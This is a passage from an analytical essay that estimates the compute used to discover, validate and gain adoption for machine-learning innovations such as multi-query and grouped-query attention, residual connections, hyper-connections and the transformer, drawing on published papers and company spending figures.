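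Greenblatt warns that his three examples, which he used because Sanderson and colleagues had, are unrepresentative. A large single advance is easier to notice, so researchers probably find it earlier and with less compute, and it is more likely to help over a wide range of scales. Modern models also contain many modest improvements, which are easier to miss.

A good idea can also fail a small test. Sutskever told Patel that a correct idea may fail because of a bug, and that a researcher can't tell from the data alone whether to keep debugging or give up. He relies on a conviction about how things ought to work, which "sustains you when the experiments contradict you". If he is right, the inventors needed good judgement as well as a small experiment. But an equally strong conviction would also keep a researcher working on a bad idea.

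### Smaller experiments, but many of them

Greenblatt's view still allows that compute matters. In the discussion under Josephson's article, he accepts that larger experiments probably produced the versions of these inventions used in current models, though he is unsure how much the refinements added. He also finds it quite plausible that the unpublished methods of today's laboratories are much harder to predict from small runs than the famous inventions were.

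He also expects that having less compute would slow research considerably. This is consistent with his thesis, because a limit on compute restricts the number of experiments as well as their size. Testing 1,000 ideas at 10^19 FLOP each would occupy one H100 for more than nine months, even though each run would count as small.

For a rough estimate, he assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' working speed times the square root of compute. Cutting compute to a fifth would then slow progress by a factor of about 2.2. He also derives an exponent of 0.43 for compute from a survey used for the AI 2027 forecast, which gives a factor of 2.0, and he settles on about 2. If AI systems did all the research, the same cut would also reduce the number running, and he estimates that progress would slow by a factor of about 3.5.

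In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by about 40 percent, exactly as much as doubling how fast researchers work. He assumed the formula's exponents rather than measuring them on the history of deep learning, but they show how much the two sides disagree.

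## What it cost to find, validate and recognize published innovations

Josephson and Greenblatt disagree about multi-query attention partly because they are measuring different things. Josephson's claim covers both developing and validating an invention, whereas Greenblatt's estimate of 10^19 FLOP or less covers the compute it took for the inventors to see their idea working. They could both be right if finding an invention takes much less compute than proving that it works. To check, we need to separate what it took to find each innovation, to validate it and to recognize its importance.

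Discovery cost is the compute the inventors used to get a promising working version, including failed attempts. It leaves the least evidence, because researchers rarely publish their early runs. The smallest published run that shows the effect roughly indicates how much compute one successful test needed, but not how many failed tests came before it.

Validation cost is the compute used to show that an innovation works reliably and at the scale where it will be used. The evidence is in the original paper's main comparisons and in later papers that test it in bigger models. These papers usually give the number of parameters and tokens, which is enough to calculate the compute.

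Recognition cost is the compute used, often by others, before the field accepted and adopted the innovation. The technical reports of large models show when this happened, but the compute is hard to estimate because a company that trains a huge model with a new method does so mostly to get the model. A large comparison by another laboratory can also count towards both validation and recognition, so adding the two would count some runs twice.

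### Multi-query attention in theory and in small runs

Noam Shazeer's argument for multi-query attention, in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), starts with arithmetic. In ordinary attention, each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token, and stores the key and value. The head compares the current token's query with earlier tokens' keys to weight those tokens, then adds up their values using the weights. Multi-query attention gives each head its own queries but stores only one key and one value per token, which all the heads share.

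Fetching the keys and values is a bottleneck mainly when the model generates text, because in training it processes all the tokens of a text at once and can use each fetched vector many times. Shazeer divided the amount of memory the chip must access by the number of arithmetic operations. For ordinary attention, the result is proportional to

n/d + 1/b

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, d is the length of the vector that represents each token, and b is the number of texts the model generates at once. Chips can do arithmetic up to about 100 times faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so when this ratio is near 1 they spend most of their time waiting. Generating more texts at once shrinks 1/b but does nothing about n/d. If h heads share their keys and values, the ratio becomes

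1/d + n/(d × h) + 1/b

The troublesome term is now h times smaller. This supports Greenblatt's point that the benefit was predictable. The formulas leave out constant factors, though, so they predict the trend better than the exact speed.

The arithmetic can't show whether sharing makes the model worse, so Shazeer trained models to find out. His translation models had 211 million parameters and took about two hours each on 32 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. That is about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per model, counting source tokens only in the encoder and target tokens only in the decoder. His language models had 192 million parameters and took about 10^19 FLOP each. Training all 14 models in the paper took about 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could do in under three days.

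Multi-query attention hardly changed quality. In Shazeer's language models, perplexity rose from 29.9 with ordinary attention to 30.2 with multi-query attention. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Four other models saved the same amount of memory by using fewer heads or shorter vectors, and they scored between 30.9 and 31.2. So the small runs also showed that multi-query attention lost less quality than the more obvious ways of saving memory.

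The twelvefold speed-up came from a test in which a translation model generated 128 tokens for each of 1,024 texts. This took about six seconds with ordinary attention and half a second with multi-query attention. The models had eight heads, so the stored vectors shrank only eightfold, and implementation details presumably account for the rest of the speed-up. The test didn't need trained models, because training doesn't change how fast a model generates tokens.

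Josephson writes that the benefits "were not immediately apparent" because the first tests used small models, where memory was not a major concern. But Shazeer's timings show that memory was already the bottleneck in a model with 211 million parameters.

### What large models added

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google presented in 2022, was an early large model with multi-query attention. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, studied how to run it quickly. The memory it needs for keys and values is again a matter of multiplication:

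numbers stored per token = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values × vector length

PaLM has 118 layers and 48 heads. Pope and colleagues compared it with a version that used ordinary attention and vectors of 128 numbers. That version stores about 1.45 million numbers per token, or 2.9 megabytes at two bytes each. For 512 texts of 2,048 tokens, this comes to about 3 terabytes, which matches the figure Pope and colleagues give and is three times the size of the model. With multi-query attention and vectors twice as long, the same texts need about 130 gigabytes.

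But the saving disappears when the model runs on many chips and attention is divided in the usual way, with each chip given some of the heads. Because all heads share one set of keys and values, every chip needs its own copy. With 512 texts on 64 chips, this arrangement could handle only 165 tokens per text, compared with 330 for ordinary attention. Pope and colleagues divided the texts among the chips instead, which raised the limit to 10,700. The problem did not arise in Shazeer's speed test because each core already handled its own texts.

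Validating this does take resources, but more in chips and engineering than in training. Pope and colleagues measured the speed on a version of PaLM with only eight layers. They also found that the gain was small for short texts, and they could not notice it in a benchmark with 60 tokens of input and 20 of output.

It isn't obvious that the gain from multi-query attention grows with model size, though Sanderson and colleagues assume it does when they class the method as scale-dependent. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), on a family of models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, calls the method "disproportionately effective for larger models". Larger models have more heads, so sharing keys and values among the heads removes a larger fraction of them. But Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, point out that the stored keys and values grow in proportion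 to a model's width, while its parameters grow with the square of the width. For texts of the same length, keys and values are therefore a smaller part of a large model's memory traffic. Both effects follow from the model's design and don't depend on training.

Training did reveal a flaw in multi-query attention. When Ainslie and colleagues trained several mid-sized models with it from scratch, the loss repeatedly jumped, and the finished models broke down as soon as the team fine-tuned them on tasks with long inputs. Their remedy was grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. It ranges from multi-query attention, with a single group, to ordinary attention, with one group per head.

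They tested this on T5-XXL, a large Google model for tasks such as summarizing and translating:

| Attention in T5-XXL | Average score | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| Grouped-query, eight groups | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| Multi-query | 46.6 | 0.24 |

Grouped-query attention with eight groups kept nearly all of the quality of multi-head attention and the speed of multi-query attention. Ainslie and colleagues converted an existing model, which took 5 percent of the original training compute, or about 600 chip-days. They lacked the compute to train a grouped-query model of that size from scratch for comparison.

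Ainslie and colleagues credit Markus Rabe with independently developing grouped-query attention, and the Falcon team also devised it on its own at about the same time. Since several groups thought of it within months, the idea was probably not hard to find once people had a reason to look for it.

Other developers then tested grouped-query attention at very different scales. The Falcon team trained models of one and three billion parameters on 30 and 60 billion tokens respectively, which took about 2 × 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP per run. Neither form of sharing keys and values reduced performance much, and models with eight sets of them performed close to those with ordinary attention. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained three models of 30 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, using ordinary, multi-query and grouped-query attention. Each run took about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, 25 to 150 times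 as much as Falcon's. Grouped-query attention again performed about as well as ordinary attention, and better on average than multi-query attention. In the speed tests, the model with ordinary attention ran out of memory with 1,024 texts of 256 tokens, while the other two kept running.

Meta's runs mostly confirmed what the Falcon team had found with far less compute, so they don't show that answering the question required runs of that size. They were probably still a sensible precaution before Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter model.

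Multi-query attention took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP to demonstrate convincingly, counting only the two translation models that show the basic comparison. The founding paper's experiments took about 10^20. PaLM adopted the method about two and a half years later, and sharing keys and values became common after about four years, mostly as grouped-query attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's use of this form in models of up to 405 billion parameters. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls grouped-query attention the new standard replacement for ordinary attention, and his *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes a model from November 2026 that still uses it.

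The long wait probably came from low demand and had little to do with the compute needed for a convincing test. In 2019 few organisations ran large language models for many users, so few needed a method that made generation cheaper. The need grew with PaLM and its successors, which were expensive to run.

### A catalog of 36 innovations

We can't tell from one invention what is typical. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew his 36 innovations from the technical reports of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors. He chose methods the developers had used, rather than methods that many papers cite. All 36 concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

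For each one he went to the original paper and estimated the compute for every model the researchers had trained, ablations included, and added it all up. In some cases he asked the authors. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. A selection from his table shows how widely the totals vary:

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute in the paper (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
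| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 6 hours |
| AdamW | 2017 | Changes how Adam keeps parameters small | 1.8 × 10^19 | 12 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | Replaces step-by-step reading with attention | 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | Encode word order by rotating vectors | 9.6 × 10^19 | 3 days |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Simplifies layer normalization | 1.4 × 10^20 | 4 days |
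| SwiGLU | 2020 | Changes the nonlinear step in each layer | 5.6 × 10^20 | 16 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Reorders attention to suit the chip's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 days |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Lets groups of heads share keys and values | 1.9 × 10^21 | 8 weeks |
| Tensor parallelism | 2019 | Splits each layer's arithmetic among chips | 7 × 10^22 | 5.5 years |
| DeepMind's scaling laws | 2022 | Set the best split between parameters and data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 8 years |
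| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses many small, specialized sub-networks | 1.2 × 10^23 | 9 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 31 years |

These totals are for whole papers, so the individual runs were smaller. Some totals are large because of the question the paper studied. A scaling law, for instance, is only useful if it is based on many models covering a wide range of sizes.

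Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Most of these divide or reorder the same calculation to use the chips better. The result is mathematically identical, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to check that it still learned well. A few training steps were enough to measure the speed.

All of these experiments were tiny when measured in operations, but some needed a lot of hardware. Experiments on two methods for dividing models among chips used the equivalent of about 1,100 and 1,500 A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100. Most of the other seven needed far less, from under one A100 to about 250. Someone with a single chip could not have done most of these experiments. The limit of 10^19 FLOP is therefore a poor guide to whether small-scale experiments could have found methods for coordinating many chips.

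The catalog is also the basis for Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap at GPT-2's training compute. His table shows how this depends on the size of the cap:

| Cap on the total compute in a paper (FLOP) | Innovations below the cap |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 11 of 36 |
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 |
| 3.15 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 35 of 36 |

"About half" is correct if GPT-2 took an estimated 10^21 FLOP or so. With Bhatia's higher estimate of 5 × 10^21, the count would be 23 of 36. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute and would fall under any such cap. Of the other 27, only 9 fall below 10^21 FLOP.

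A cap on hardware gave a similar result, with about half of the innovations possible on eight H100s. This result is less certain because hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 innovations, including most of the recent and expensive ones.

Barnett concluded that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, since those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of research. That would be surprising if the important inventions needed as much compute as Josephson has in mind. But Barnett counts each innovation once, whether it made training slightly more convenient or many times more efficient, so a cap that blocked half of the innovations might block much more or much less than half of the progress.

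### Spent, but not necessarily needed

Barnett's totals understate what the inventions required because they omit failed experiments, most later tests, and the earlier work that an innovation builds on. The entry for grouped-query attention, for instance, excludes both Shazeer's experiments and the training of the models that Ainslie and colleagues converted.

Checking a published method can take more compute than the paper that introduced it. The catalog lists 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP for a 2022 paper that introduced a method for training a model to fill in missing text from the middle of a document, and 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP for DeepSeek's own tests of the same method two years later.

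The totals also don't show how much compute was necessary. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier, so he calls his figures a lower bound on the compute used, but not on the compute required.

The same problem affects his estimate of growth. He rounds two trends to a doubling every year. The operations used per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold. At 2.53-fold a year, operations increase about 100-fold in five years. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

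Barnett found that papers with more hardware also used more operations. This fits the idea that researchers used the chips they had, though it doesn't rule out that newer inventions are harder to demonstrate. The mix of papers may matter too. Several of the recent entries that used the most operations come from DeepSeek, which had large clusters and wanted to know whether each method would work in its own models. Barnett notes that companies tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's.

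If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation among those that use significant compute will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. But researchers under a cap would probably change what they work on and look for methods that take less compute to test.

### The experiments behind a released model

Published papers leave out most of the exploratory work, but company accounts give some idea of its total cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training and added $2 billion for research, assuming that OpenAI spreads its research costs over two years. The press reports were based on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so part of the year's spending was projected.

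Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared all three:

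| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI therefore spent more than nine dollars on other research and development for each dollar it spent on final runs, Z.ai about seven, and MiniMax between three and four. The MiniMax estimate is the least certain, because about 40 percent of its final-run spending went to one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million.

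Only some of the remaining money went to testing ideas. It also paid for generating artificial training data and for training models that the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to look for bugs.

Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. If Denain and Wu are right, much of the spending at the frontier goes to discovery and validation that followers can avoid.

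These accounts are good evidence that experiments use a lot of compute in total, but they don't show how large each experiment was. At $2 per GPU-hour and normal training efficiency, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on things other than final runs would buy about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for about 150 runs the size of GPT-4 or 300 million at the small-scale limit.

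## Residual connections

Residual connections are the famous invention for which experimental compute is easiest to calculate. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" tested them on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures, and on ImageNet, the main image benchmark of the day, and gave enough detail to work out the compute of each run. Both sets of tests led to the same conclusion, although the largest ImageNet run took about 1,700 times as much compute as a typical CIFAR-10 run.

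### Why deeper networks did worse

By 2015 image-recognition networks had grown from AlexNet's eight layers to as many as thirty, and their accuracy had improved. But beyond a certain depth, adding layers made them less accurate. The deeper networks made more errors even on their training images, so overfitting was not the cause. He, Zhang and colleagues called this the degradation problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

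This result is strange because a deep network can always imitate a shallower one. A trained 20-layer network would make exactly the same predictions with 36 more layers that pass their input on unchanged. So the best possible 56-layer network can't be worse than the 20-layer one, but training failed to find it.

He and colleagues, then at Microsoft Research, changed what the layers had to learn. In a residual network, the output of a block of two or three layers is

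y = x + F(x)

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. The identity path, or shortcut, carries x forward unchanged. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push F(x) towards zero, which should be easier than making several nonlinear layers reproduce their input. The shortcut has no parameters and takes almost no arithmetic.

Three months later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what the shortcut does to the gradient, which measures how the error responds to small changes inside the network. Applying the formula from block l up to a later block L gives

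x_L = x_l + sum of F(x_i) for i from l to L − 1

Differentiating this gives

gradient at l = gradient at L × (1 + derivative of the sum with respect to x_l)

The 1 comes from the identity path, which carries the gradient from the late block back to the early one at full strength. A plain network lacks this term, and its gradient is a product with one factor per layer. If every factor is 0.9, fifty layers shrink the gradient to about half a percent of its original size.

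Scaling the shortcut brings the product back. If each shortcut multiplies its input by 0.5, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.5 to the power of the number of blocks, which for 54 blocks is about 6 × 10^-17. He and colleagues tried this in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, and the network did not converge well. When they also halved F(x), the network trained but misclassified 12.35 percent of test images, compared with 6.61 percent with the unscaled shortcut.

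This calculation doesn't fully explain why plain networks got worse with depth. In their 2015 paper, He and colleagues checked the gradients in their plain networks and found them healthy, thanks to normalization layers. Training three times as long didn't solve the problem. They guessed that very deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, and left the cause for later work.

### Highway networks

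Carrying information forward by addition was an older idea. The LSTM, from 1997, has a memory that it updates at each step by adding to it, so the gradient can survive over many steps. In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, in *Highway Networks* (2015), applied the same principle to the layers of a deep network. The output of a highway layer is

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

H(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute, and T(x) is a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the layer copies its input. The three researchers, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, started training with the gates near 0, a technique they took from work on the LSTM.

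*Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the longer version of the highway network study, compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST. It searched 100 combinations of hyperparameters for both kinds of network, so that bad settings wouldn't decide the result. The plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers but got worse with more layers. The highway networks with 50 and 100 layers did about as well as the shallow ones, and at 100 layers their training loss was more than 100 times lower than that of the plain network.

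Each layer had about 5,000 parameters, so training a 100-layer network for even a thousand passes through MNIST's 60,000 images would take only 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or half a second on an H100.

Experiments on MNIST were enough to show that very deep networks could be trained, but it took a slightly harder dataset to show that the extra depth was useful. Srivastava and colleagues switched off single layers in trained 50-layer highway networks. On MNIST, about 60 percent of the layers contributed almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, switching off any one of the first 40 or so layers noticeably hurt performance.

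Residual connections amount to highway layers without the gates. Kaiming He and colleagues describe the two as concurrent work. In their 2016 comparison on CIFAR-10, a network with highway-style gates had an error of 8.70 percent at the best setting they found and failed at several others. The plain shortcut, which has no gates to tune, had an error of 6.61 percent.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

He and colleagues ran their main comparison on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The plain and residual networks had the same number of layers and parameters. These are the shares of validation images that each network misclassified:

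| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the only visible benefit of residual connections was faster learning early in training. At 34 layers, the residual network's error was 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the network without them. With 152 layers and a type of block that required less computation, the error fell to 21.43 percent.

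They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. The plain networks got steadily worse between 20 and 56 layers, and at 110 layers their error exceeded 60 percent. The residual networks kept improving:

| Layers | Parameters | Error of the residual network | Compute per run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 270,000 | 8.75% | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| 32 | 460,000 | 7.51% | 3.4 × 10^15 |
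| 44 | 660,000 | 7.17% | 4.8 × 10^15 |
| 56 | 850,000 | 6.97% | 6.2 × 10^15 |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% | 1.2 × 10^16 |

A network of 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty, but its test error rose to 7.93 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and the dataset was small.

The compute figures use a rule from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, in which training compute is the number of operations for one prediction, times three to include learning from it, times the number of images processed. Based on its layer sizes, the 56-layer network does about 125 million multiplications per prediction, each with an addition, for a total of 250 million FLOP. It trained for 64,000 steps of 128 images, or 8.2 million images, which gives 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP. An H100 could do that much arithmetic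 in 15 seconds, though such a small network would leave most of the chip idle.

For the 152-layer network, He and colleagues report 11.3 billion multiply-adds per prediction. They trained it for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, which comes to about 10^19 FLOP. That is right at the limit for a small-scale experiment today, but it was about three times the trend for record-setting systems at the end of 2015. Two years later, Stanford DAWN, a research project that recorded training times and costs, spent ten days and $1,113 training a network of this design on eight rented K80 chips. At the same price per operation, the 56-layer run would have cost about 65 cents.

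The CIFAR-10 run was also close to small for its time. It used about 1/500 of the compute of the record trend and 1/1,700 of that of the team's largest run. A 2011 image network from IDSIA had already used 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *training cluster size*.

### Depth mattered more than compute

Residual connections made almost no difference to final accuracy in an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, even though that run took 270 times as much compute as a 56-layer run on CIFAR-10. The benefit depended on depth, and a researcher can train a deep network with little compute by keeping the layers narrow and the images small. Someone who tested residual connections only in shallow networks could have used a lot of compute and still concluded that they hardly mattered.

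The same thing happened with a variant of the shortcut. In 2015 the team replaced the identity path with a learned transformation in a 34-layer ImageNet network, which lowered the error slightly. When they made a similar change to a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, the error nearly doubled, from 6.61 to 12.22 percent. The CIFAR-10 experiment took less compute but showed the problem more clearly because its network was deeper.

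The effect is also easy to reproduce. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) describes a test with simplified networks, repeated from ten random starting points. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.5 in the plain networks, but by only 1.5 in the residual networks.

Designing such a test does require knowing that depth is what matters. In 2015 this wasn't hard to guess, because the best image networks had been getting deeper every year and the degradation problem was the obstacle to making them deeper still. The CIFAR-10 runs show that a small experiment would have been enough to find the idea, though He and colleagues may not have found it that way, since they present those runs as a further study after ImageNet.

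The ImageNet results mostly made residual networks better known. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57 percent, counting an answer as wrong only if the right class was not among the top five guesses. GoogLeNet's error the year before was 6.66 percent. Residual networks also won that year's main contests in finding objects in pictures. These results provided some validation too, by showing that the gain carried over to large photographs and to other tasks. But the IDSIA group had published the central finding seven months earlier, using MNIST. The competition winner became the standard design rather than the IDSIA design, which must be partly because its formula was simpler.

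Even a large company's laboratory had to rely on small-scale experiments. In 2016 He and colleagues started repeating their shortcut experiments on ImageNet and saw the same difficulties as on CIFAR-10, but stopped the runs early because of limited resources. Training their 1,001-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 27 hours on two GPUs, while training a 200-layer network on ImageNet took three weeks on eight GPUs.

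### Hyper-connections

For most of the next decade the shortcut hardly changed. Then *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, 2024) widened it from one stream of information to several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to them with another set of weights. A small matrix mixes the streams with one another. The network learns all these weights. The layers themselves stay the same width, so the extra arithmetic is negligible.

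All their language models trained on 500 billion tokens, so even the smallest, with a billion parameters, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, 300 times the limit for a small-scale experiment. Four streams lowered this model's loss from 2.811 to 2.781, while learned weights on a single stream made it slightly worse. In a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters, training converged 1.8 times faster. A difference of 0.03 in loss is about what SwiGLU gains at 10^17 FLOP, so a small test could easily miss it. These experiments don't show whether it would.

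None of the billion-parameter runs with hyper-connections had sudden jumps in loss. But when Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with them for *mHC* (2025), its loss surged at around training step 12,000. They attributed this to the compounding that He and colleagues had described in 2016. The signal passes through one mixing matrix after another, and nothing keeps their combined amplification near 1. An amplification of 14 percent per matrix, for example, grows to about 2,600-fold over 60 matrices. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the measured amplification peaked at about 3,000-fold.

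DeepSeek's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires every entry of the mixing matrix to be zero or positive and every row and column to sum to 1. Mixing then only averages the streams, and a product of such matrices has the same property. The peak amplification fell to about 1.6, and the final loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual model. The benefit shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. The compute-equivalent gain may still grow with size, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute in a larger model.

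Later work suggests that the mixing is mostly unnecessary. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, compared the options in two mixture-of-experts models:

| Residual path | Loss with 15 billion parameters | Loss with 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shortcut | 1.678 | 1.579 |
| Four streams, constrained mixing | 1.659 | 1.561 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 1.660 | 1.561 |

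This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues' finding that mixing supplied most of the gain, but they added unconstrained mixing before the learned reading and writing weights. Zhang and colleagues found that either of these alone gives nearly the whole benefit, so whichever is added first appears to supply most of the gain. Constrained mixing with fixed reading and writing weights did no better than the ordinary shortcut.

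Without mixing, each stream again has an identity path, as in 2015. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent language models use this version because it performs about as well as DeepSeek's and slows training less. The Qwen Team also dropped the mixing from its four-stream model (*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, 2026).

Stability is still the hardest part to judge from ordinary small runs. DeepSeek's version lets a layer's output grow by a factor of up to two as it enters the streams. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, reports that this produced ever larger outliers at that model's scale and depth, until the developers lowered the factor to one during training. Researchers can provoke some of these failures earlier by setting the learning rate too high. When the Qwen Team trained at moderate scale with four times the best learning rate, its previous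 design broke down repeatedly, while the new one stayed stable. The full training run, of a model with 125 billion parameters, then had no spikes.

The earliest convincing evidence for the original residual connection took about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, the compute needed to train plain and residual networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The nine ImageNet networks in the original paper's main comparisons took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, excluding the object-detection work and the extra models for the competition. Image recognition researchers adopted residual connections within months. Google's Inception-ResNet-v2 used them by early 2016, and the transformer included them when it was introduced in 2017.

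## Attention and the transformer against recurrent networks

Before 2017, the best translation systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time with a recurrent network, and used attention as an addition. "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, whose main novelty was to drop the recurrence and keep the attention. The transformer also has a residual connection around every attention step.

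### How attention works

In an early recurrent translation system, an encoder read the source sentence and updated a vector after each word. A decoder then wrote the translation from the final vector. The whole sentence had to fit into that vector, and the network tended to lose information about distant words. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to solve this problem. It lets the decoder look back at any position in the source sentence (*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*, 2022).

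Self-attention does the same thing within a single text. Each token gets a query, a key and a value vector, and the layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query or key. QK^T holds the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to 1.

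Suppose the token "it" can attend to "dog", "barked" and itself, and its query is (1, 1, 1, 1). Then d is 4 and √d is 2:

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| it | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The output for "it" is the weighted sum of the values, (7.1, 2.9), which comes mostly from "dog". Without the division, "dog" would get a weight of 0.87. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones make the softmax so lopsided that the network gets almost no gradient to learn from.

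### Why a transformer trains in parallel

An LSTM computes its state at each token from its state at the previous token. A chip must therefore process a 1,000-token text in 1,000 sequential steps, no matter how many operations it can do at once. Processing many texts in parallel helps, but the chip's memory limits how many fit.

During training, a transformer doesn't have to process tokens one after another as a recurrent network does. The whole text is already known, so the chip can compute the queries, keys and values of all tokens together and predict every next token at the same time. A mask sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero so that the model can't use the tokens it is being trained to predict. The model can't generate new text in parallel this way, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

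Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer for a text of n tokens and vectors of length d:

| | Recurrent layer | Self-attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must happen in order | grows with n | constant |
| Longest path between two tokens | grows with n | constant |
| Number of operations | grows with n × d² | grows with n² × d |

A short path makes it easier to learn how distant words relate. In the last row, attention does better for single sentences, since a sentence of 50 tokens is much shorter than the smaller transformer's 512-number vectors, but recurrence does better for very long texts.

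Parallel training saves time, not operations. A compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP leaves it out.

### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained the transformer on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. They scored translations with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| System | BLEU, German | BLEU, French | Compute, German (FLOP) | Compute, French (FLOP) |
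|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Mixture-of-experts system | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Ensemble of convolutional systems | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

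The German result is clearer than the French one, because one sentence in the paper lists the larger model's French score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would put it slightly behind the best ensemble.

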